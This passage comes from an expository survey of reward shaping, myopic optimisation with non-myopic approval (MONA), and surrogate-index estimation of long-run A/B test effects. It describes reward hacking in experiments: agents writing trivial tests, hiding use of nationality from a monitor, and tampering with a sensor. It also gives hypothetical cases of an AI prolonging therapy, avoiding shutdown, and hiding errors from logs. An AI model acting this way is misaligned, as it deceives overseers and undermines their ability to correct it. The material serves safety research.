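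If the optimiser counts the whole future, errors in the potential don't change the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this remains true even if the developer keeps revising the potential during training. Errors can still slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the initial value estimates. A poor potential therefore has the same effect as poor initial estimates, which the system has to correct through experience.

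A one-step optimiser has no such protection because it never counts the later payments that would cancel the error. In the three-state example, it stays in the middle state if the potential there is more than 1.19 too high, an error of about 6%. More generally, if every estimate is within e of the true value, a one-step optimiser can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward, which is 198e at γ = 0.99. The loss is zero if the errors don't change any choice.

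Errors in a learned advantage can be harmful even with a long horizon, because they don't necessarily cancel out. Knox and colleagues trace one such error to comparisons between clips of equal length. Adding the same amount to the score of every step doesn't change which clip has the higher total, so the data doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. If the best actions score 0.01 instead of 0, a system can gain without limit by going round in a loop, and if they score −0.01, it does better to end the task as soon as it can.

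Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid problems, comparing a system that added up the learned scores over many steps with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from two facts: whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total, and whether the truly best policy ended the task. Including clips that continued after the task ended, with no further reward, brought the scores of the best actions closer to zero but did not remove the error. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest.

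### Which tasks are at risk

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation: the system cannot often visit high-reward states, and it can often visit states that have high value but give well below average reward. Changing the wait in the three-state example while keeping M at 20 shows why the first property matters.

| Average steps in the common state per round | Degree of conflation above which staying in the middle state wins |
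|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 1 | never |

Tasks that end when they succeed are especially vulnerable to this problem, because the system can collect the final reward only once. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that learns from comparisons of professional transcripts. A therapist may first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually build up to longer periods. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, the AI could keep asking for one-minute attempts and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would leave. The researchers acknowledge that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but think the AI might then exploit another intermediate goal.

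The other hypothetical case is a system that people want to shut down. If the learned reward function gives reward for steps towards shutdown, the system may avoid the final step so that it can keep receiving reward.

Marklund and colleagues do not prove that the two properties cause the same failure in larger environments. The first and third theorems cover only the three-state example, and a general theorem is left for later work. They also doubt that a real learned reward would be an exact weighted average of reward and value. They expect the standard algorithm to learn some mixture of the two when clips are longer, but they do not derive it. They report no training experiments of their own, so how often the fault occurs in practice remains unknown.

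Chat assistants mostly avoid this problem currently because their training episodes usually end with the reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to a discount factor of zero between turns. An assistant that earns a high score for bringing a user close to a solution therefore can't increase that score by keeping the user there for ten more turns. It could if a developer began adding up the same scores over whole conversations. For the same reason, an overseer can reward an action for its expected later benefit, as long as the optimiser counts only the reward for that step.

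## Can training on a deliberately short horizon make a system safer?

A longer horizon helps only while the later rewards remain trustworthy. Suppose a company trains an agent to run its customer service and uses the score on a monthly satisfaction survey as the reward. Good service scores 6 out of 10 every month. The agent could instead spend January arranging for the survey to reach only a few easy customers, then neglect everyone else. January's score would drop to 3, and every later score would rise to 9. Good service earns a higher total reward over one month (6 versus 3), but rigging the survey earns more over a year (102 versus 72).

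This mismatch is the reverse of the one in a feed ranked for clicks. The optimiser counts survey results over twelve months, but the survey measures satisfaction only until the agent interferes with it. The agent gains from interfering if its horizon is three months or longer.

Rigging the survey is multi-step reward hacking because the agent must redirect the survey and then concentrate on the customers who receive it. Redirecting it alone loses points. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action, such as flattering a customer just before the survey, earns a high reward. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to, so one turn of a dialogue is usually a step.

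Developers normally deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail more often for multi-step hacks, because the agent has more possible plans, its early actions can damage later checks, and it can reach situations no human has seen.

### How MONA works

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the agent's incentive to set up such plans, whether or not anyone would detect them.Instead of the discounted sum of rewards, myopic training counts only the reward at the current step, rₜ. The agent then gains nothing by preparing a hack, but it also gains nothing by preparing anything useful. MONA therefore adds an approval reward, Aₜ, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

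rₜ + Aₜ.

The overseer can be a person, a research team or another model, and can ask the agent to explain itself, but must not look at what the action went on to cause. In the survey example, an overseer in January sees the agent changing a mailing list for no obvious reason. This only has to seem less useful to her than answering customers, even if she doesn't recognise it as cheating.

To apply MONA to a language model, the researchers split each recorded episode into single steps and train on each step using only its own reward. In most process supervision, an overseer also scores every step, but training still credits early steps with the scores of later ones.

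Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what training gives an agent an incentive to control. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could raise the score that training maximises. This requires a path in a causal diagram from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward included in the score. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, the score includes only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the immediate result of its action, but no later state or reward.

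Two further theorems concern performance, measured by the environment's own reward and assuming perfect optimisation. MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the value that policy would obtain from the next state onward, just as a one-step optimiser does with a perfect potential. If the approval instead equals the value an expert would obtain by taking over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The first result also reveals a danger, because if the environment's reward is a survey that the agent can rig, an overseer who predicted future scores perfectly would approve of rigging it.

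### The test-writing experiment

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, ignoring how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the code score. The model already coded well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

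Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get the full rating, worth 0.1, and the agent's code would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones, while MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues trained an ordinary agent and a MONA agent with ten random seeds each and gave both the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent sorted the list. Returning the input took eight fewer characters than the correct one-line solution, which was worth 0.016 in reward. Later in training, the ordinary agent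 wrote programs that returned the same constant whatever the input.

The ordinary agent ended with a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but wrote worse code, scoring much lower on the ten to twenty held-out tests for each problem. Farquhar and colleagues plot these scores as curves without stating final values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. The MONA agents tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to prefer them.

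In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's designers, discussed a gap in this explanation. If trivial and thorough tests earn the same reward, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner thinks the rating model gave slightly higher ratings to fuller tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers the bias realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer giving lower ratings to behaviour that seems strange, even without knowing what is wrong with it.

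### Loan reviews and a gridworld

In another setting, the agent summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. In the data, cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that relied on cash flow alone could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

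Across five seeds, ordinary training pushed the score above 0.4, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality. MONA's benefit in this setting therefore seems to come mainly from training the summary without the later decision's reward, rather than from the monitor.

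The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A sensor ends the episode when it registers a box, but an agent that interferes with the sensor can score twice. Episodes last up to 50 steps, so the researchers could vary how many steps the optimiser counted. With accurate approval, an optimiser that counted one step did the intended task, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers changed the task so that the hack took more steps, longer horizons stayed safe. Developers can't rely on this because they won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take.

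MONA could also undo a hack. An agent that initially always tampered with the sensor learned the intended behaviour under MONA in about as many steps as an untrained agent did.

Farquhar and colleagues built all three settings to make hacking easy to produce and observe, so the results don't show how often hacking would arise elsewhere. A fourth setting gave an inconclusive result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders in a series of auctions to collude, since each was certain to value half the lots more highly than the other did. The bidders tried several ways of coordinating, then settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

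### When approval is noisy or depends on outcomes

In the gridworld, the researchers took the approval from the value function of a policy that did the task properly, then added varying amounts of random noise. An agent that optimised over one step did the task more reliably when there was less noise. With more noise, the agent had to optimise over more steps to succeed, which brought it closer to the horizons where hacking begins. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave strong performance and no hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

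Letting outcomes influence the approval was much more damaging. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the monitor's judgement of each summary with the reward from the decision it led to, which was made by a frozen copy of the model. Training still counted only one step, but the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

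| How the overseer scores an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Excludes useful actions whose purpose the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
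| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world and uses the result | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The line between prediction and outcome is less sharp than it appears in the table, because every competent overseer has learned from past outcomes. But she must not see the consequences of the particular action she is scoring. Farquhar and colleagues relax this slightly for agents that operate a computer. In reply to a reader, they recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, since this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

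### Objections and replies

#### Lost performance

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that look bad to the overseer. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not have found it. They consider the loss worthwhile for strongly superhuman systems with unreliable rewards, because a plan the overseer can't understand may be brilliant or a reward hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

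The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Lindner told Filan that he can often recognise an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of, and an agent can learn from that recognition. Filan pointed out that Lee and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur, and Lindner liked the idea. The experiment would be informative because Go's final score is perfectly reliable, whereas the researchers deliberately made the rewards faulty in all three MONA settings.

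#### Single-step hacks

MONA does not prevent flattery, because a flattering reply gets its thumbs-up immediately. Most chat assistants already learn from one reply at a time, and GPT-4o still became sycophantic. In the coding experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty on length kept this from increasing their reward, but MONA alone would not have prevented it.

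Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers can detect and fix single-step hacks more easily, since an agent can do less in one step to mislead its overseer or cause harm. How much less depends on the size of the step, because even writing and running an entire program counts as one step if nobody responds until it is done. They advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm.

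#### Approval that the agent can manipulate

Under the incentive theorem, the agent still has a reason to influence its approval. Filan raised this with Lindner using an argument by Richard Ngo, who wrote a critique of myopic training in 2020. Ngo argues that an overseer who imagines the future before scoring an action can be wrong about it. For example, she might approve an AI's first paragraph because it suggests a book that will sell well, without foreseeing that the book will sell as propaganda. Her approval would then reward the first step of a bad long-term plan.

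Filan and Lindner worked out when this happens. An overseer who can't see that an action leads to a high score won't reward it for that reason. One who foresees both the score and the bad way the agent will get it will mark the action down. The problem arises when the overseer foresees the score but not how the agent will get it. Filan gave the example of an agent that hands its task to an outside company. The overseer can predict that the company will meet its target, but not how. Lindner agreed that approving the handover would bring the outcome back into the reward. He thinks this combination of good and bad foresight is unusual, but he has no general method for ruling it out.

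One reader asked Farquhar and colleagues whether training on long computer tasks would just teach the agent to impress its judges. The team suggested having AI debaters argue over two possible next steps until a human rater can choose between them. The rater would be told to mark down any step she can't follow. The team conceded that on a long enough task she might become too confused for her choices to mean much, but argued that judging the final result of weeks of work would be even harder.

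MONA also can't rule out multi-step hacks. Each step might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might have goals that its reward never encouraged and use one step to commit itself to a later plan.

#### Whether to use it now

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA. They wrote that serious reward hacking was still rare, that developers could usually detect and patch it, and that more monitoring was the better first response. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even occasional disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. The general advice depends on how reliably developers can find hacks, so it needs revisiting as agents become more capable.

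### A test with learned approval

In most of the gridworld experiments, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, which no developer would have for a real problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with simple classifiers that learned from examples. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The agent's approval was the first probability minus the second.

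| Approval in the gridworld | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Ideal | 0% | 99.9% |
| Learned, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that the original team released, so they confirm its analysis but don't independently repeat the training. The last row is from a small pilot. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the zero could mean either that the approval was safe or that the agent learned very little from it. Longer runs could show which explanation is right.

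The hack classifier also makes the test easier than the problem MONA is meant to solve, which is hacks that nobody recognises. Somebody had to identify hacking in the examples before the classifier could learn to predict it.

Readers of the original work have suggested other variants, including one in which a weaker, trusted model acts and a stronger model only advises it. The stronger model earns reward when the weaker model approves the advice. Farquhar and colleagues replied that if developers also train the weaker model on results, it will learn to accept whatever advice works and stop being a check on the stronger one.

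### Foresight approval or hindsight feedback?

MONA keeps the consequences of an action out of its reward, whereas Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation adds simulated consequences, which made their shopping assistant much more useful. Farquhar and colleagues regard the loan experiment with the frozen model as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They would use foresight approval for future superhuman systems and find other remedies for flattery.

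The two results are compatible because a different measurement was flawed in each. The honest and dishonest choices in the earlier television example illustrate one flaw, and the two ways of summarising a loan application illustrate the other.

| Choice | Judged in advance | Judged by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that the television lacks 8K | 0 | 0 |
| Claim that it has 8K | 0.8 | −1 |
| Summary that ignores nationality | No penalty | Up to 0.4 |
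| Summary that reveals nationality undetected | No penalty | Up to 1 |

In the loan setting, the outcome itself is wrong, unlike in the shop, where only the customer's expectation is wrong. The loan data reward decisions that the developer considers unfair, so simulating the outcome more accurately would only strengthen the incentive to use nationality.

Hindsight feedback is therefore the better choice when the outcome is a fact the agent can't change, such as whether a television has 8K, and when the person judging in advance has to rely on the agent's word. The simulation must also be independent of what the agent says. These conditions are most likely to hold for a single piece of advice whose result someone can check.

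Foresight approval is better when the agent acts many times, can affect how its results are measured, or can achieve a good score by means the developer would reject. It requires an overseer who understands the individual steps and has information of her own. A shop employee with the product data could mark down the false claim about the television without simulating anything, so the two methods would agree. The methods conflict most when the overseer knows little and the outcome measure is unreliable, and then neither is safe. Shortening the optimiser's horizon doesn't resolve that conflict, since the agent in the loan experiment had a horizon of one step and still exploited the frozen model.

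### Why measuring for longer can backfire

A developer who keeps ordinary training might hope to catch tampering by measuring outcomes over a longer period. Suppose a coding agent earns reward for how its software performs in the first hour, and learns to hide errors from the logs. Months later, customers report the errors. The company labels those episodes as failures and trains on them, and the tampering appears to stop.

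Training may have taught the agent not to tamper, or it may have taught the agent to avoid only the tampering that the company would discover within a few months. In the second case, an agent built for a one-hour task now considers events months away, and its remaining failures are the ones the company is least able to find. Extending the period again would repeat the problem over a longer timescale.

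Selection could have a similar effect without teaching any agent anything new. Imagine 100 candidate policies, of which 60 are honest, 35 tamper whenever it benefits them within the hour, and 5 behave well for now because they pursue a longer-term goal. Penalising detected tampering removes the 35 and raises the share with long-term goals from 5% to about 8%. If none of the candidates were honest, only those 5 would remain. The risk therefore depends on how common honest policies are among the candidates, which nobody knows for future systems.

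One reply is that agents would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly. Some of it would be discovered and cost the company money, which would give managers a reason to look for the cause. But training the agent further on the discovered cases would also remove the visible problem, usually faster and for less money than finding out why the agent tampered. Competitors that chose this fix would put pressure on other companies to do the same.

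Another reply is that companies don't need to reward agents for distant outcomes. They can divide the work into tasks with clear short-term measures, such as making a page load faster, and have separate agents write, test and review the code. This gives each agent less incentive to pursue distant outcomes. But managers must then settle disputes between agents with more software expertise than the managers have, and an agent rewarded for finding bugs has an incentive to exaggerate them.

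Researchers could test for the problem by giving a trained agent a chance to tamper that seems undetectable even in the long run. An agent that takes the chance has learned to avoid discovery. The same argument is a reason to keep some late evidence out of training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A company could use reports that arrive months later to decide whether to withdraw an agent or redesign its task, without also using them as a reward. Choosing between versions this way still favours agents that hide their failures well, but much less than training on every episode does.

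## How well do short-run measurements predict long-run effects, and how can the error be bounded?

Results that take months to arrive can't inform a decision due this week, so companies try to predict them from early measurements. Online platforms have the best record of how well this works, because they have tested some changes over both short and long periods. In an A/B test, a platform makes a change for a random group of users and compares them with users who don't get it. The short-run effect is the difference between the groups after a week or two, and the long-run effect is the difference after months or years.

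### How often early and late results disagree

Published results from several companies suggest that effects rarely change sign over time, as most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop believed. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

The largest comparison, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect on a daily metric averaged over 63 days. The predictions agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time on whether a version was significantly better than the existing one, significantly worse, or neither.

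That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of versions had no significant effect over the full 63 days, and a forecaster who always answered "no significant effect" would be right that often. With the 14-day prediction, the share with no significant effect was about 86.5%. Since the two shares differ by 7.5 points, the verdicts can have matched in at most 92.5% of cases, so the published numbers are slightly inconsistent.

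Launch decisions are a harder test of the 14-day prediction. Of every 100 versions that deserved a launch based on 63 days of data, it identified 65. It also picked about 17 others whose benefit was not significant at 63 days, but none that was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are still better overall. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to get the same total gain, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. The argument assumes that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones.

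The two horizons also overlap, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Suppose a change raises daily use by 1 unit for 14 days and then lowers it by 0.2 units for the other 49. The average effect over 63 days is still slightly positive, at 0.07 units, so the change would look beneficial at both horizons even though people end up using the service less.

Reversals occur, and the workshop participants associated them with three kinds of change. Game companies can raise revenue by charging players aggressively, then lose it when the players leave. In Airbnb's pricing tests, the time between booking and stay can distort short-run results. The best-documented cases involve content quality, and Sigerson and colleagues collect several.

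| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters from its ranking | About 0.4% more impressions after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
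| Bing made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

If they had relied on early activity figures, Facebook would have dropped the filters and YouTube would have kept the trashy videos. Facebook discovered that the early effect reversed by using a long-run holdout, a group of users who go without a feature for months or years while everyone else has it. The Netflix comparison would have missed a reversal that took this long.

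Most of the workshop paper's 25 authors work at platforms such as Pinterest, Netflix, Meta and Google, and they acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Workshop participants thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers. But platforms reserve long experiments for their most important changes and usually stop a test early if results are very good or very bad. A company that ends almost all its tests within three months can rarely see an effect that reverses after a year.

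The size of an effect changes over time much more often than its sign. At Pinterest, a test of notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. Participants from social media said that a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its long-run value exponentially, a one-week test shows only about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

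Despite these problems, participants found it hard to improve on the autosurrogate, which uses the short-run effect on a metric to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes after multiplying by a fixed factor. Zhang and colleagues used a version that gives each early day its own weight. An autosurrogate works less well for rare events such as booking a holiday, and for revenue when the company can raise it now in ways that reduce later use. It also has no obvious form when the outcome can't be measured in the short run, such as the number of people active over a month when the test lasts two weeks.

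### Predicting an outcome from several early measurements

In such cases, a company can combine several different early measurements into one prediction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to do this with two groups of people. The experimental sample contains people who randomly did or did not receive a treatment, along with their early measurements but not their long-run outcomes. The observational sample contains people with known early measurements and long-run outcomes, but no record of who received the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

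1. In the observational sample, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the early measurements and from background facts such as age.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experimental sample. Each person's prediction is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates. An experiment shows that they raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a chance of graduating that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.3 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

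The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions. One is unconfoundedness, which means that, after adjusting for the background facts, nothing that affects the outcomes also influenced who received the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.

Surrogacy means that once the early measurements are known, whether a person received the treatment makes no difference to the expected long-run outcome. It requires full mediation, meaning that the whole long-run effect passes through the early measurements. If smaller classes improve children's self-control as well as their test scores, and self-control raises graduation rates without affecting test scores, an estimate based on test scores leaves that benefit out.

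Comparability means that the same early measurements predict the same outcome in both samples. A relationship measured ten years ago may no longer hold, for example if employers now care less about a diploma.

Random assignment does not guarantee surrogacy, even when the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measurement. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a streaming service where customers with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Suppose two customers each watch ten hours a week, but only one has an improved list of recommendations. The other probably has more free time, since she reached ten hours without the improved list, and is therefore more likely to stay, even though both watch the same number of hours.

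A company with only these two samples can't test surrogacy, because nobody in them has both a known treatment and a known long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues tested it with a California job-training programme that had recorded who was treated and tracked their outcomes for nine years. They hid the later outcomes of participants in Riverside and predicted them from the early results, using a model fitted in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of data, their estimate was close to the actual nine-year effect on employment. They propose building a library of such results, so that later studies of job training could rely on early measurements that have already predicted long-run effects well. But all four places ran the same programme in the same state, which made comparability more likely.

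### How large the error can be

A linear model with one early measurement shows how much each failure matters. Let s be the short-run effect of a change and b the fitted slope, meaning how much the long-run outcome rises with each unit of the early measurement in the observational data. The estimated long-run effect is b·s. The true effect is

(b − c)·s + d.

Here c is the part of the slope that comes from confounding, such as free time that raises both viewing and loyalty, and d is the direct effect, which bypasses the early measurement. Subtracting the truth from the estimate gives an error of

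c·s − d.

In the linear model of Bibaut and colleagues, c has a simple form. If one more unit of free time raises viewing by g and retention by h, then

c = g·h · (variance of free time)/(variance of viewing).

With equal variances, g = 0.5 and h = 0.2, c is 0.1.

Suppose a change increases viewing by 4%, so s = 0.04, and the fitted slope b is 0.5. The company estimates that retention will rise by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2%. If c is 0.1 and the change also annoys people in ways that don't yet affect viewing, with d = −0.03, the true effect is (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.04 − 0.03 = −0.014, so retention falls by 1.4%. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a short-run measure improves but the long-run outcome gets worse.

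A developer rarely knows c and d but may be able to set limits on them. Suppose c is at most C and the direct effect is no worse than −D. If b and s are positive, the estimate can be too high by at most C·s + D, so its sign is safe as long as this is smaller than the estimate itself:

D < (b − C)·s.

The table shows the largest harmful direct effect that leaves the sign safe when b is 0.5.

| Short-run effect, s | Estimate, b·s | C = 0 | C = 0.1 | C = 0.3 |
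|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

Confounding alone can't reverse the sign unless c is larger than b, which would mean more viewing reduces retention. A direct effect can reverse the sign more easily, especially when the short-run gain is small. If C is 0.1 and D is 0.01, the developer can trust the sign only when the short-run effect is above 0.025. Most A/B tests produce very small effects, so even a minor direct effect can reverse the sign.

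Past experiments can help to set C, because they show how much the long-run outcome moves when a company changes the early measurement at random. If the relationship between the two has changed since the observational data were collected, the difference in slope also counts towards c. Setting D requires long-run tests. For each test, the developer subtracts (b − c)·s from the measured long-run effect to get d. A few such tests give only a rough idea of the worst case.

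The formula assumes that an extra hour of viewing has the same value for every customer, but the paradox can also arise when the value differs between customers. Suppose 90% of customers are loyal, and a change makes them watch 10 more minutes a day with no effect on whether they stay. The other 10% are thinking of leaving, and the change makes them watch 5 fewer minutes a day and become 2 percentage points more likely to cancel. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes a day, while retention falls by 0.2 percentage points.

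### Tests against known outcomes

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the better results for the surrogate index, from work with *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. The first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers and cut the price for the treated group from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. A subscriber who would have stayed anyway paid $15.52 less over that period. The discount makes money only if it prolongs the average subscription by more than about 2.2 weeks at full price, and revenue from the eight weeks isn't enough to tell whether it does.

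Yang and colleagues predicted long-run revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, then used the predictions to choose who should get the discount. Once the actual long-run revenue was available, they chose again using that instead. The two targeting rules performed about equally well, with no statistically significant difference, and the rule based on predictions did better than rules based on short-run proxies. Across this experiment and a second one with 95,000 subscribers, they estimate a gain of $4–5 million over three years compared with the newspaper's existing practice. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using predictions, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison of the two rules had little power to detect a difference.

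The Pandora experiment was less encouraging. For 21 months, the service randomly varied how many advertisements its listeners heard, so researchers could measure the long-run effect. They then tried to estimate the same effect from non-experimental data. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the researchers used detailed controls, repeated observations of the same listeners and several other standard corrections. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

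Pandora's researchers needed to know the size of the effect, whereas *The Boston Globe* only needed to know who should get a discount. Yang and colleagues prove that choosing a targeting rule requires somewhat weaker assumptions than estimating an average effect. For example, if every prediction were 20% too high, the same people would still get the discount. Participants from two organisations at the workshop reported that their observational indices led to good launch decisions even when the estimates were biased.

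### Changes that stay in place

Unlike an eight-week discount, a new ranking algorithm normally stays in place, and each further week of exposure has its own effect. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that in such cases the surrogate index estimates the effect of a change that ends when the early measurement is taken, while the company wants to know the effect of keeping the change in place.

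Suppose a new feed adds 1 point to users' satisfaction every week, and 80% of any extra satisfaction carries over to the next week. After two weeks, users are 1.8 points more satisfied. If the feed stays, the gain grows to about 4.7 points by week 12. But the surrogate index is fitted to data from people who never had the new feed, and among them extra satisfaction fades by 20% each week. It therefore predicts that the 1.8-point gain will shrink to 0.2 points by week 12.

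Tran and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how users with the new feed change from one week to the next, then project those changes forward. Reinforcement learning systems estimate value with the same calculation. Here, the change to the service is the policy and the weekly outcome is the reward. This method does not require full mediation, but it does require weekly patterns that persist and a description of users detailed enough to predict what they will do next. For example, a two-week experiment cannot detect a loss of trust that begins in the third month.

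Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, tested a related method on two long experiments at the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users. They used only the early data from each experiment to forecast the later effects, then compared the forecasts with what had happened. On average, the bias was 59.8% smaller than with two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. About 40% of the simpler forecasts' bias therefore remained, even though the same people were using the same product throughout.

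### Why the confidence intervals are too narrow

Estimates from a surrogate index often look more precise than direct measurements of the long-run effect. The standard error of a difference between two groups is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, and predictions vary less than real outcomes. If the early measurements explain a share R² of the variance in the long-run outcome, the standard deviation of the predictions is √R² times that of the outcome. With an R² of 0.1, the confidence interval is about a third as wide as with the real outcome, ignoring uncertainty in the fitted model.

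The worse early measurements predict the outcome, the more certain the estimate looks. A nearly useless proxy gives almost everyone the same prediction, which produces a very narrow interval around zero.

If its assumptions hold, the surrogate index makes estimates of long-run effects more precise. In the job-training test, it reduced standard errors by 35%. Achieving the same reduction without it would have required more than twice as many participants. But the confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for c·s − d.

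In the earlier example, the estimate was 0.020 and the true value was −0.014. With a standard error of 0.003, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.014 to 0.026, which excludes the true value. Adding more users would narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate. A developer who believes that C is 0.1 and D is 0.03 could widen the interval by C·s + D = 0.034 on each side. It would then run from −0.020 to 0.060, which includes the true value and shows that the sign is uncertain.

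### Learning from many past experiments

A company can avoid confounding by estimating how much retention rises with viewing from past experiments instead of from differences between users. For each experiment, it needs the short-run effect on viewing and the long-run effect on retention. Since the company assigned the changes at random, differences in users' free time can't explain why experiments that raised viewing more also raised retention more.

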